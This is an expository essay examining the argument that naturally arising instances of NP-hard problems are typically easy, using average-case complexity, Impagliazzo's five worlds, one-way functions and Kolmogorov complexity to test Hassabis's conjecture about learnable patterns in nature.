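# The argument that problems arising in nature and society are structured and typically easy

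## The argument and the terms it uses

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Many problems people care about are NP-hard, which means, roughly, that no known algorithm is fast on every input, and most researchers expect that none will ever be found. The standard example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. Yet chip makers run SAT programs on large formulas every day and usually get an answer.

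The structure argument is the claim that real instances of computational problems get their structure from the processes that produce them and are therefore typically easy. On this view, the formulas engineers write down are far from arbitrary. Circuits, road networks and living cells all came out of particular processes, which may leave regularities that an algorithm can exploit. Some defenders of the argument infer that complexity theory sets little limit on what a capable agent, human or artificial, can do.

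### Instances and the worst case

An instance is one concrete case of a problem, such as one particular map of cities for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through all the cities on a map. The problem is the whole infinite collection of such maps, together with the question. How long an algorithm runs depends on the instance as well as on its size; some sorting programs finish sooner if the list is already partly in order. To get one number for each size, complexity theorists take the maximum. In the notation that Mertens (2002), in *Computational Complexity for Physicists*, uses, the worst-case time is

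$$T(n) = \max_{|x|=n} t(x)$$

where $t(x)$ is the running time on instance $x$ and the maximum runs over every instance of size $n$. One dreadful map among a trillion harmless ones fixes the value of $T(n)$.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time $T(n)$ on an input of size $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$. Theorists call such algorithms efficient and call exponential-time algorithms inefficient. If the running time is $2^n$, for example, adding one element to the input doubles it.

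A problem can be easy even if it has a huge number of candidate solutions. Suppose a company wants the cheapest set of phone lines that connects its 100 offices. There are $n^{n-2}$ minimal ways to connect $n$ offices, which for 100 offices comes to $10^{196}$. An algorithm can find the cheapest in roughly $n^2 \log n$ steps by starting from one office and repeatedly adding the cheapest line that reaches a new one. A short proof shows that it never has to remove a line. Nobody has found a similarly fast way to solve the travelling salesman problem on the same map.

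The structure argument is often presented by citing the size of a search space. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis, who heads the AI company Google DeepMind, cites $10^{300}$ possible protein structures and $10^{170}$ possible positions in the board game Go to show how surprising it is that programs can handle either. The phone company's problem has $10^{196}$ possible networks, a number between those two, yet it is easy even in the worst case. So the size of a search space is poor evidence that natural structure helped a program succeed.

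### NP, reductions and heuristics

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Sudoku is the homely example: filling in the grid may take hours, while checking a full grid takes a minute. A small SAT formula looks like this:

$$(p \vee q \vee \overline{r}) \wedge (\overline{p} \vee r) \wedge (\overline{q} \vee \overline{r})$$

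Here $\vee$ means "or", $\wedge$ means "and", and a bar means "not". Each bracket is a clause, and each variable or negated variable in it is a literal. Setting $p$ and $r$ to true and $q$ to false satisfies the formula, while setting all three to true makes the last clause false. Checking whether an assignment satisfies a formula is trivial, but finding one that does means choosing among the $2^n$ possible assignments to its $n$ variables.

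If every clause has two literals, the problem is 2-SAT, which is easy even in the worst case. If one literal in a clause is false, the other must be true. An algorithm can pick a value for one variable, follow the forced consequences, and try the opposite value if they lead to a contradiction. If they don't, every clause it touched is satisfied and it never needs to revisit the choice. With three literals per clause (3-SAT), a false literal leaves a choice between the other two, and an early choice can turn out wrong much later. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT.

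A reduction is a fast translation of the instances of one problem into instances of another. For example, Mertens reduces the problem of whether a network contains a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed walk that visits every node exactly once, to the travelling salesman problem by putting linked nodes at distance 1 and all other pairs at distance 2. With $n$ nodes, a round trip of length $n$ through all the nodes exists exactly when the network has a Hamiltonian cycle, so a fast algorithm for the travelling salesman problem would also give a fast one for Hamiltonian cycles. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-hard. NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if NP differs from P, the class of yes-or-no problems that polynomial-time algorithms solve. Almost all complexity theorists believe that the two differ, but nobody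 has proved it.

The maps this reduction produces don't look like road maps, because every distance is 1 or 2, in a pattern set by an unrelated network. Someone who routes delivery vans can reasonably doubt that such maps are relevant to her work, and this doubt is a simple example of the structure argument. But a restriction that sounds natural may still leave a problem hard. For example, colouring the nodes of a network with three colours so that no two linked nodes match is NP-hard, and it remains NP-hard for networks that can be drawn on flat paper without crossing lines.

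A heuristic is a method that often works but has no guarantee about its speed or the quality of its answer. Always driving to the nearest unvisited city is a heuristic for the travelling salesman problem. Most SAT programs are heuristics because they have no guarantee of speed, though any answer they give is correct. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* describes a formula on which they do badly. It encodes the claim that $n+1$ pigeons fit into $n$ holes with at most one pigeon in each. A person sees at once that this is impossible, but the usual SAT algorithms take an exponential number of steps trying different arrangements. The formula is very regular, but regularity helps only an algorithm that can use it.

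### What "NP-hard" describes

NP-hardness is a property of problems, not of single instances. For any one instance, or any finite collection of instances, there is a program with the answers built in that prints them immediately. When a commenter on Aaronson's blog asked whether the P versus NP question was itself in P or in NP, Aaronson answered that it was in neither, since the classes concern infinite families of questions and this is only one question.

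The folding of one protein, or one day's delivery round, therefore cannot be NP-hard, and neither event can conflict with an NP-hardness theorem. The same data can also belong to different problems. A table of distances that defines a travelling salesman instance could also list the costs of assigning workers to tasks, and the cheapest assignment can be found in polynomial time.

When researchers call an instance hard, they mean that the best algorithms they have tried take very long on it. This is a finding about those algorithms on instances of that size, and a new algorithm may change it.

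### Forward and inverse problems

A forward problem is to find what a given starting state leads to, and the inverse problem is to find a starting state that leads to a wanted result. In an example Aaronson borrows from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, most people can quickly work out whether 43 × 37 is 1591, but far fewer can quickly find the prime factors of 1591. A computer does both instantly for numbers this small. As the number of digits $n$ grows, however, schoolbook multiplication takes about $n^2$ steps, while the fastest known factoring method takes about $2^{n^{1/3}}$. Most internet cryptography depends on that gap.

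If the forward direction is fast, anyone can check a proposed starting state by running it forward, so the yes-or-no version of the inverse problem is in NP. If P equalled NP, all such inverse problems would be easy too. Nature only runs forward, but an engineer who wants a molecule with a particular effect has to solve the inverse problem. Evidence that physical processes are easy to simulate does not show, without further argument, that her problem is easy. The forward direction is not always easy either. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Hassabis counts chaotic systems, in which tiny differences at the start lead to unrelated outcomes, among the open questions for his view.

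### Three readings of "easy"

People who call real instances easy may mean that an algorithm solves them exactly. A chip designer checking whether a circuit can ever give a wrong output needs an exact solution, because an assignment that satisfies 99% of the clauses is useless to her.

People who call these problems easy may instead mean that an algorithm solves them well enough. A delivery company can use a route that is slightly too long, and Mertens remarks that good tours are not very difficult to find even on large maps, but the best tour is. Hassabis relies on this reading. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, by Hassabis and Manyika (2026), he says that he suspects P is not equal to NP, but that a great deal of computation done in advance seems to let a program answer some very complex questions "approximately optimally" in polynomial time. His main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's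 program for predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, which learned from about 150,000 known structures and now produces a plausible shape within seconds. Another is AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at Go, something that does not require perfect play. None of this conflicts with a theorem about exact solutions, although for some problems even finding a rough approximation is NP-hard.

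The extreme form of precomputation is a table that lists the answer to every possible instance, and such a table grows exponentially with the length of the input. A compact trained network can replace the table only if the instances share regularities. Hassabis's point about precomputation therefore depends on the structure argument and gives it no independent support.

On the remaining reading, nature solves the instance by running forward in time. Proteins fold in milliseconds, Hassabis says, so "somehow physics solves this problem". But the state a molecule settles into may not be its ground state, the configuration of lowest energy. Whether it is has to be measured separately.

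In practice, people mix these readings. Aaronson (2019), in *NP-complete Problems and Physics*, reports that some practical people find it blindingly obvious that P differs from NP "in real life", and that he meets just as many who find the opposite equally obvious. He says the usual reasons for thinking P equals NP in real life are that SAT solvers work so well and that physical systems relax so easily into their ground states. The solvers are evidence of exact solution and the physical systems are evidence about nature, so they support different claims.

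Aaronson reported the opinion but did not share it. He asks people who hold it why they are not rich from mining Bitcoin, a digital currency that pays whoever first solves certain puzzles, since those puzzles can be written as SAT formulas. A commenter objected that such a formula would have a few million clauses, so even an algorithm whose running time grew as $n^3$ would need a very heavy computation. This is a fair objection to using Bitcoin to test whether SAT can be solved in polynomial time, but it does little to support the claim that SAT is easy in practice.

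### The argument in steps

Defenders of complexity theory have long had to answer the complaint that it studies the worst case, while good heuristics might handle most instances that actually arise. Aaronson replies in his essay that theorists now also study average cases, and that whoever rejects the conclusions of the best available theory owes an explanation. The structure argument offers one:

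1. The instances that agents meet come from physical, evolutionary or human processes.
2. Those processes are restricted, and produce only a small part of the instances that a problem's definition allows.
3. The restriction makes the instances easy.
4. Agents meet only such instances.
5. Worst-case theorems therefore bind agents little.

In the best-known recent version of the argument, Hassabis (2024) conjectured in his Nobel lecture that any pattern in nature "can be efficiently discovered and modelled by a classical learning algorithm", where "classical" means running on an ordinary, non-quantum computer. He explained in a podcast interview that evolution shaped living things, weathering shaped mountains, and comparable processes shaped the orbits of planets, so what survived is not random and a neural network can learn whatever pattern it has. He allows that factoring large numbers may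 be an exception, if the numbers turn out to hold no pattern.

Step 1 is nearly a truism. Step 2 is an empirical claim, and we can measure how narrow the range of real instances is by studying industrial formulas, protein sequences and evolved organisms.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Researchers test this step by proving theorems about whether problems become easy under a precise restriction, for example that a fast program generates the instances or that only neighbouring parts of a system interact. They also run experiments that add structure to generated formulas or remove it. Comparing instances with and without the structure is necessary because, as Mertens observes, NP-hard problems are typically easy even when the instances are drawn at random from a reasonable collection, and really hard ones appear only near certain critical settings. If random instances are often easy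 too, the ease of industrial ones may owe less to their origin than the argument supposes.

Step 3 can also become true by definition. When a commenter asked Aaronson whether some natural principle makes practical problems easy, he answered that, by a universal principle of logic, all easy problems are easy, and that the challenge is to work out which ones those are. He concedes in his essay that "structured instances" is hard to define. If it means only "the instances our programs can manage", step 3 can't be used to predict anything about the next instance.

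Cryptography is the obvious challenge to step 4, because people deliberately generate its instances to be hard. Selection effects are another challenge. If engineers drop the problems they cannot solve, the recorded instances will look easy regardless of how hard problems are in general. In *Demis Hassabis Is Wrong About Computability*, Walczak raises the related objection that nobody can simulate an open-ended world to search it for what works. He grants that Hassabis's claim is more about physics than computer science.

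Arguments about AI mostly concern step 5. Some authors claim to have proved that human-level AI is computationally intractable, while others deny that complexity theory constrains agents at all. Accepting the first four steps still gives only a limited conclusion here, because computation is only one source of difficulty. Moore, in *Gardens of Forking Paths*, gives the example of deciding whom to vaccinate or test first in an epidemic. The number of possible strategies makes this hard, but so does not knowing how the disease spreads, and people may disagree about what the programme should achieve.

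## Average-case theory: which distributions of instances count as natural

Average-case complexity theory makes the phrase "typically easy" exact by specifying how likely each instance is and how often an algorithm may be slow. It studies distributional problems, each of which is a problem together with a probability distribution over its instances. For example, the formulas that a chip maker's design software generates in a year follow one distribution, and formulas with randomly chosen clauses follow another. In these terms, step 3 of the structure argument is the claim that NP-hard problems become easy on average under the distributions the world produces.

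### Why plain expected time fails

One could call an algorithm efficient on average if its expected running time is polynomial. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, gives an example of what goes wrong. Suppose an algorithm takes $n$ steps on nearly every input of length $n$, and $2^n$ steps on the remaining fraction $2^{-n}$ of inputs. Its expected time is

$$(1-2^{-n})\cdot n + 2^{-n}\cdot 2^n \approx n+1$$

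Now run the same algorithm on a slower kind of computer, which needs $T^2$ steps to imitate $T$ steps of the first. The expected time becomes

$$(1-2^{-n})\cdot n^2 + 2^{-n}\cdot 2^{2n} \approx n^2 + 2^n$$

For $n=100$, squaring the running time raises the average from 101 steps to about $10^{30}$, although the hard inputs are the same and just as rare. Worst-case theory doesn't have this problem, because the square of a polynomial is still a polynomial.

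Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, consider using the median running time instead and reject it. An algorithm that takes $n^2$ steps on two thirds of the inputs and $2^n$ steps on the other third has a small median, but nobody would call it typically fast. Picking the 99th percentile would be just as arbitrary.

In 1986 Leonid Levin proposed taking a small power of the running time before averaging. An algorithm is polynomial on average if, for some $\varepsilon > 0$,

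$$E[T^{\varepsilon}] = O(n)$$

where $O(n)$ means "at most a constant times $n$". In the example, $\varepsilon = 1$ works for the original algorithm. For the slowed-down version $\varepsilon = 1/2$ works, because the square root of $T^2$ is $T$ and the average is again about $n+1$. If a slowdown turns $T$ into $T^k$, dividing $\varepsilon$ by $k$ undoes it.

Bogdanov and Trevisan prove that Levin's condition is equivalent to a trade-off between time and rarity. For some polynomial $p$ and some $\varepsilon > 0$, every time limit $t$ must satisfy

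$$\Pr[T \geq t] \leq \frac{p(n)}{t^{\varepsilon}}$$

The slowed-down algorithm passes with $p(n) = n$ and $\varepsilon = 1/2$. The algorithm that is slow on a third of its inputs fails for every choice of $p$ and $\varepsilon$, since at $t = 2^n$ the left side is still 1/3 while the right side is almost zero for large $n$.

Impagliazzo reads the condition as a contest between someone who poses problems and someone who solves them. If the poser draws instances at random until one takes the solver $t$ steps, she has to draw about $t^{\varepsilon}$ of them, up to a polynomial factor, so her advantage is at most polynomial. This is a good formal version of what defenders of the structure argument believe, which is that hard instances exist but take more work to find the harder they are.

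The definition also has a version for algorithms that may give up. The algorithm receives a tolerance $\delta$, runs in time polynomial in $n/\delta$, and may answer "don't know" on at most a fraction $\delta$ of the inputs, but never gives a wrong answer. A looser definition allows wrong answers on that fraction. In 1995, Impagliazzo did not know whether all of NP could be easy on average under one definition but not the other. The difference matters in practice because a chip designer can tolerate an occasional "don't know" from her verification program, but a false "no errors found" could cost her a lot of money.

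### Computable and samplable distributions

Average-case theory has to exclude some distributions. Levin found that average-case and worst-case ease coincide under the universal distribution, so a theory that covered every distribution would reduce to worst-case theory.

Levin restricted his theory to computable distributions. A distribution is computable if a fast program can work out, for any string, the total probability of all strings up to and including it in alphabetical order. A distribution is samplable if some fast randomized program outputs each string with the probability the distribution gives it. Every computable distribution is samplable, because a program can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and search for the first string at which the running total exceeds it.

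The reverse almost certainly fails. Suppose a program picks a secret true/false assignment at random, then draws a fixed number of random three-literal clauses, keeping only those the secret assignment satisfies. The program runs quickly, but the probability that it outputs a given formula is proportional to the number of assignments that satisfy the formula, because any of them could have been the secret one. Anyone who could compute these probabilities could therefore count a formula's satisfying assignments, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. More generally, Bogdanov and Trevisan state that the two classes of distributions coincide exactly when counting solutions to NP problems is easy.

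Researchers who treat samplable distributions as the natural ones argue that whatever produces the instances, whether a river system, a breeding population or an engineering department, runs for a limited number of steps, and that a computer should be able to imitate each step. Bogdanov and Trevisan write that one can argue that any distribution occurring "in nature" should be samplable. *Notes on Levin's Theory of Average-Case* likewise argues that the theory need only cover samplable distributions, since an efficient process generates the instances.

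Natural distributions may not all be samplable in polynomial time on an ordinary computer. Such a computer may be unable to simulate quantum processes quickly, so the sampler might have to be a quantum program. The time limit is also polynomial in the length of the instance, and some short instances have very long histories. A protein a few hundred amino acids long came from billions of years of evolution, which is a lot of computation for such a short string.

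The bigger difficulty for the structure argument is that the class of samplable distributions includes whatever any fast program could output, even a program written to produce hard instances. If NP problems were easy on every samplable distribution, the structure argument would be right about everything that a bounded process can produce. If some samplable distributions make them hard, the argument could still be right about rivers and proteins, but its defenders would have to explain why natural processes don't produce the hard distributions, and the fact that those processes are bounded would not be enough.

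### Uniform inputs are enough for hardness

Impagliazzo and Levin proved in 1990 that, for NP as a whole, a clever generator can't produce harder instances than coin flips do. If some samplable distribution makes some NP problem hard on average, then the uniform distribution, under which all strings of a given length are equally likely, also makes some NP problem hard on average.

The proof builds on a reduction of Levin's. A reduction between distributional problems must translate instances correctly, and it may produce any particular instance at most polynomially more often than the target distribution does. Otherwise it might map typical instances of the first problem to the few instances on which the algorithm for the second is slow. Levin used such reductions to find a hardest problem, bounded halting, which asks whether some sequence of guesses makes a given program accept a given string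 within $t$ steps. If bounded halting is easy on average for randomly chosen programs and strings, then every NP problem is easy on average under every computable distribution. The reduction compresses each instance with a code that gives an instance of probability $p$ about $\log(1/p)$ bits, so the compressed instances look almost like uniformly random strings. The program in the bounded halting instance decompresses the string and solves the original problem.

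Samplable distributions break this step, because computing $p$ may be infeasible. Impagliazzo and Levin got around this by replacing each instance with a short random fingerprint. The fingerprint's length should be about $\log(1/p)$, which is unknown, so the reduction tries all lengths. Two instances may share a fingerprint, which would make a yes or no answer ambiguous, so the reduction requires a solution and checks that it fits the original instance. Replacing the instance with the random bits $r$ that the sampler $S$ consumes would also give an NP question about a uniformly random input, "is $S(r)$ a yes-instance?", but a solver is then given $r$, which may reveal the answer, as in the example with the secret assignment.

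This theorem supports the structure argument less than it may seem to. It does rule out the possibility that NP is easy on random inputs while devious or natural processes produce hard ones. But the problem it shows to be hard under the uniform distribution is not the original one but bounded halting with random programs, which nobody meets in practice. Bogdanov and Trevisan add that if any NP problem is hard under some samplable distribution, then every NP-hard problem is hard under some samplable distribution, though a very unnatural one. They concede that the theory is of little use for understanding a natural problem under a natural distribution. In particular, the theorem does not show that random 3-SAT formulas are as hard as industrial ones, or the reverse.

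### Hard instances with a known solution

A one-way function $f$ is fast to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. More exactly, if $x$ is a random input of length $n$, any fast algorithm given $f(x)$ finds some $x'$ with $f(x') = f(x)$ with a probability that eventually falls below $1/n^c$ for every $c$. So, as Bogdanov and Trevisan point out, no algorithm can quickly invert $f$ on even the easiest 1% of outputs.

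Anyone who has a one-way function has a fast recipe for hard instances:

1. Pick a random $x$.
2. Compute $y = f(x)$.
3. Pose the problem "find an $x'$ with $f(x') = y$".

The poser knows a solution, $x$. Because $f$ is fast to compute, the problem is in NP, and Cook's theorem turns it into a SAT formula. Multiplying two large random primes is the usual candidate for $f$.

This also makes some decision problems hard on average. From a one-way function one can build a pseudorandom generator, a fast program that stretches a random string of $n-1$ bits into one of $n$ bits that no fast algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. One hard problem is then to decide whether a given $n$-bit string is a possible output of the generator. At least half of all $n$-bit strings are not. Suppose a fast algorithm for this problem never errs and returns "don't know" on at most a quarter of random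 strings. Then it returns "no" on at least a quarter of them. It never returns "no" on outputs of the generator, so it distinguishes them from random strings, which no fast algorithm can do.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP. Nobody has derived their existence from NP-hardness either, although Diffie and Hellman, who introduced public-key cryptography, speculated in 1976 that an NP-complete problem might provide one. *NP-hard problems aren't always hard*, a short online note, explains that this is difficult because NP-hardness concerns the attacker's worst case, while the owner of a code needs nearly every key to be hard to break.

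One-way functions matter for Hassabis's conjecture about patterns in nature. He allowed that factoring might be an exception if large numbers hold no pattern, but the product of two primes does have a pattern, in the sense that one multiplication of two numbers half its length generates it. If factoring is hard, no efficient algorithm finds that pattern. The conjecture therefore needs a reason, beyond the existence of a pattern, why the patterns that natural processes produce aren't similarly hard to find.

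### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Nobody knows which of these hardness assumptions are true. Impagliazzo sorted the possibilities into five worlds and illustrated them with a story about the teacher who asked the young Gauss's class to add the numbers from 1 to 100. The teacher, whom Impagliazzo calls Professor Grouse, wants revenge and is looking for a problem that Gauss can't solve. He has to be able to show the class the answer afterwards, so the problem must be in NP. Impagliazzo ignores some practical questions, such as whether an algorithm that takes $n^{100}$ steps is useful, and assumes that if a fast algorithm exists, people know it.

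In Algorithmica, P equals NP or something equivalent for practical purposes holds, so any problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently can also be solved efficiently. Real instances are easy, as the structure argument claims, but only because instances from any source are easy, not because real ones are structured.

In Heuristica, NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average under every samplable distribution, so the strongest version of the structure argument is true there. The teacher Grouse may need a week to find a problem that takes his pupil Gauss more than a day to solve. Impagliazzo at first calls this world indistinguishable from Algorithmica for practical purposes, but then withdraws the claim because the time to solve an instance depends on the time someone spent producing it. Suppose that solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and that each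 solution suggests the next problem, as happens in mathematics. Then the total effort triples in every round. If the first problem took a day to think up, the eleventh takes $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ days of work to produce, or about 160 years.

His other example comes from chip design. To find the smallest circuit that does a certain job, one could build a fast program that tests whether a circuit does the job, then search for the smallest circuit that passes. In Algorithmica both stages work. In Heuristica the tester works on most circuits, but the smallest ones, which are all the designer cares about, may be exactly the rare circuits on which it fails. An agent that optimizes hard may thus leave the distribution on which its tools are reliable, which is a reason to doubt step 4 of the argument even in Heuristica, the world most favourable to it.

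Pessiland, which Impagliazzo considers the worst of the five, has problems that are hard on average but no one-way functions. *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004), a post on a complexity theory blog, summarizes it as a world where people could easily create hard NP problems, but none to which they know the solution. Grouse can therefore defeat Gauss only with problems that Grouse can't solve either. A program that outputs a problem along with its solution starts from random bits. If no function is one-way, Gauss can work back from the problem to bits that would have produced it, run the program on them, and read off a solution.

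A weaker structure argument would therefore hold in Pessiland. An instance would typically be easy to solve if the process that made it also made its solution, as when an engineer designs a circuit together with a proof that it works. Hassabis's conjecture would also be plausible there, since Impagliazzo notes that without one-way functions there is a general method for learning the behaviour of an unknown fast program from examples of its inputs and outputs.

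In Minicrypt, one-way functions exist, but two strangers cannot agree on a secret over a public channel. Grouse can finally beat Gauss by posing hard problems that he knows how to solve. In Cryptomania, public-key cryptography also works, so Grouse and his favourite student could openly agree in class on a problem that both can answer and Gauss can't. In 1995 Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was the closest to the real world, though he called the evidence fragile because it rested on a few number-theoretic problems that people had failed to solve for about twenty years. In both worlds, the structure argument is false for samplable distributions in general, and whether it holds for instances that arise without anyone meaning harm remains open.

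None of Impagliazzo's five worlds fully describes our apparent situation, in which solvers handle many NP-hard problems that come up in practice while cryptography remains unbroken. This situation can't be Heuristica, despite the name, because cryptographic keys are generated by a fast randomized program. The keys therefore follow a samplable distribution, and in Heuristica breaking them would be easy too. Minicrypt and Cryptomania allow practical problems to be easy, but their definitions don't require it.

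The theory lacks a class of distributions, narrower than the samplable ones, that includes instances from industry and biology but excludes those from cryptography. One suggestion is that the hard problems are those that somebody designed to be hard. This may well be true as a rule of thumb, but the designer's intention is not a mathematical property of a formula, and a solver cannot use it. Other candidates come from learning theory, the study of particular families of constraints, and time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity. None has yet become an accepted definition of "practical".

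### Attempts to rule out Heuristica

If theorists could show that worst-case hardness of NP implies average-case hardness, they would rule out Heuristica as a possible world. The general form of the structure argument, which covers every bounded process, could then be true only if P equalled NP or something nearly as good held.

Ajtai showed in 1996 that random instances of certain lattice problems, which concern short vectors in regular grids of points, are as hard as the worst instances of a related problem. But these lattice problems are not known to be NP-complete. The most direct way to prove a similar result for NP-complete problems would be a reduction that sends an average-case solver a list of questions, fixed in advance, and combines the answers into a worst-case solution. Bogdanov and Trevisan proved in 2003 that such a reduction would imply that the polynomial hierarchy collapses,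 which almost all theorists believe is false.

Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma obtained a weaker positive result in 2007. If NP has no fast randomized algorithms, then for every fast algorithm there is a samplable distribution on which it often errs. But the distribution may depend on the algorithm, so it remains possible that every samplable distribution has a fast algorithm that usually succeeds on it, as in Heuristica.

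The largest step so far is a 2021 theorem by Hirahara about the polynomial hierarchy, PH, which extends NP by allowing "for all" as well as "there exists" in a question. For example, PH includes the question of whether some circuit of a given size agrees with a specification on all inputs. Hirahara proved that if every problem in PH is easy on average under every samplable distribution, then every problem in PH has an algorithm that takes at most $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ steps in the worst case, as Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*. Ignoring the constant, the bound for $n = 1000$ is roughly $2^{100}$, compared with $2^{1000}$ for trying everything. This is a large saving but still far from polynomial time. The theorem's assumption is also stronger than what Heuristica provides, since it covers PH and not only NP.

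Goldberg and colleagues characterize both average-case and worst-case easiness of PH using two versions of one problem. Roughly, the problem is to distinguish strings that some program of length $s$ prints within $t$ steps from strings that need a slightly longer program even with more time. The programs may call a subroutine that solves problems in PH. "More time" means some polynomial in $t$ in the standard version and $t$ plus a polynomial in the string's length in the mild version, which is harder because the two kinds of string are closer together. The standard version has a fast algorithm exactly when PH is easy on average, and the mild version has one exactly when PH is easy in the worst case. Ruling out Heuristica for PH, where PH is easy on average but hard in the worst case, is therefore equivalent to showing that a fast algorithm for the standard version yields one for the mild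 version.

They also prove that no relativizing argument can show this, meaning an argument that would still hold if every algorithm could call the same extra subroutine in a single step. Their proof builds on an artificial setting, constructed by Impagliazzo in 2011, in which PH is easy on average but hard in the worst case. As of October 2026, no proof rules out a Heuristica in which P differs from NP and every bounded process produces only easy instances. The evidence against such a world is that many people have tried and failed to break cryptographic codes.

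### One-way functions and short programs

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The time-bounded version, $K^t(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $t(n)$ steps, where $n$ is the length of $x$. A string with low $K^t$ has one kind of structure, in that a short program can print it quickly.

Liu and Pass tied this measure to cryptography in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) by proving that one-way functions exist if and only if $K^t$ is mildly hard to compute on average. The result holds for every polynomial $t(n) \geq (1+\varepsilon)n$ with a fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. As *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) puts it, "mildly hard" means that for some polynomial $p$, every fast randomized algorithm errs with probability at least $1/p(n)$ on uniformly random strings of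 each sufficiently large length $n$.

The proof sketch uses pseudorandom generators, which exist if one-way functions do. Their outputs have short, fast programs, while nearly all random strings have none, so an algorithm that computed $K^t$ reliably could tell the generator's outputs from random strings. For the converse, take the function that runs a given program for $t$ steps and outputs the program's length and whatever it printed. This function is fast to compute. An algorithm that could invert it could find the shortest program for a string by searching for a program of each length in turn.

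A small fraction of strings makes $K^t$ hard to compute. At most a fraction $1/n^d$ of strings have complexity below $n - d\log n$. For strings of 1,024 bits and $d = 2$, always guessing 1,024 is off by more than about 20 bits on at most about one string in a million. Yet Liu and Pass show that if $K^t$ is mildly hard to compute, it is also mildly hard to approximate to within $d \log n$ for every constant $d$. Recognizing the rare strings that do have a short, fast program is therefore as hard as breaking cryptography. The widest reading of Hassabis's conjecture would require a general detector for this kind of structure, which can exist only if one-way functions do not.

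Later work has tightened and extended these connections. Goldberg and colleagues report that in 2026 Liu and Pass obtained, under a standard assumption about removing randomness from algorithms, a reduction from worst case to average case for exactly computing a time-bounded complexity when the length limit is close to the length of the string. *Quantum Meta-Complexity Is All You Need* (2026) extends the idea to generators that run on quantum computers, which matter if nature's samplers are quantum. It characterizes one-way puzzles, a quantum relative of one-way functions, by the hardness of estimating a quantum version of $K^t$. The proof currently needs a time limit of about $2^{n/2}$ in the complexity measure, and a polynomial limit depends on a conjecture.

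The asymmetry between forward and inverse problems also appears in description length. Suppose both $x$ and $y = f(x)$ must be described in few bits, with little time allowed for decoding. If $x$ comes first, $y$ needs almost no further bits, because the decoder can compute it. If $y$ comes first and $f$ is one-way, $x$ typically needs further bits, because the decoder can't work it out from $y$ in the time allowed. Without time limits, the order makes almost no difference, a theorem called symmetry of information. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations*, cite a 2024 proof that one-way functions exist exactly when this symmetry fails on average for a time-limited measure of complexity. They also prove that the symmetry holds on average, for pairs from any samplable distribution, if the decoding program may guess. A short description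 of $x$ given $y$ then exists, but it gives no evident way to find $x$ quickly.

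## Whether a short description or a fast recipe makes an instance easy

People who call an instance structured often mean that it has a pattern, which makes a short description possible. Kolmogorov complexity makes this exact by measuring the length $K(x)$ of the shortest program that prints the string $x$. A very short program can print a million zeros, but at most one string in 512 of any given length has a program at least 10 bits shorter than itself. The choice of programming language changes $K(x)$ by at most a constant, because a program can include an interpreter for another language.

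Under this definition, step 3 of the structure argument becomes the claim that instances with low $K(x)$ are typically easy. This is false for NP-hard problems unless P equals NP.

### The universal distribution

The universal distribution gives each string $x$ the weight

$$m(x) = 2^{-K(x)}$$

The weights add up to at most 1 because the definition of $K$ allows no valid program to be the beginning of another. Up to a constant factor, $m(x)$ is also the probability that a computer prints $x$ when coin flips determine its program.

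$m$ gives simple strings far more weight than random ones. The number $2^{1000}$ gets roughly $10^{-5}$, ignoring a constant factor, while a typical random number of the same length gets about $10^{-301}$. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* therefore describes $m$ as a rigorous form of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simple explanations.

If a program of length $K(P)$ computes a distribution $P$, then, again up to a constant factor,

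$$m(x) \geq 2^{-K(P)}\, P(x)$$

So no computable process with a short program can produce an instance much more often than $m$ does. Someone who knows only that her instances come from some mechanical process has a reason to use $m$ as her guess for their distribution.

### The slowest input has a short description

Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, proved what their title states. Take any algorithm $A$ that always halts, with worst-case time $T(n)$, and let $x_n$ be the alphabetically first input of length $n$ on which it takes $T(n)$ steps. The theorem follows in four steps:

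1. A program can find $x_n$ by running $A$ on every input of length $n$ and printing the first of the slowest.
2. This program consists of $A$, a fixed search routine and the number $n$. Only $n$ changes with the length, so $K(x_n) \leq K(n) + c_A$, where $c_A$ depends on $A$ alone.
3. Any program that prints a string of length $n$ also determines $n$. For this reason all the strings of length $n$ together have a weight of at most about $2^{-K(n)}$.
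4. The share of that weight that falls on $x_n$ is therefore at least about $2^{-K(n)-c_A}/2^{-K(n)} = 2^{-c_A}$, which does not shrink as $n$ grows.

The average time over inputs of length $n$ is then at least about $2^{-c_A}\,T(n)$ and at most $T(n)$, so it equals $T(n)$ up to a constant factor.

For example, quicksort, a common sorting program, splits a list around one chosen element and then sorts the two parts. If it always chooses the first element, it makes about 11,000 comparisons on a randomly ordered list of 1,000 items, but 499,500 on a list that is already sorted. Sorted lists have short descriptions, so they dominate the average under $m$, and Li and Vitanyi add that the lists people sort in practice are often sorted or nearly so. Here the list's regularity makes the program slow. A different program would handle sorted lists quickly, but by the theorem it has its own slow inputs,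 which are also simple. No algorithm for an NP-complete problem has a polynomial average running time under $m$ unless P equals NP.

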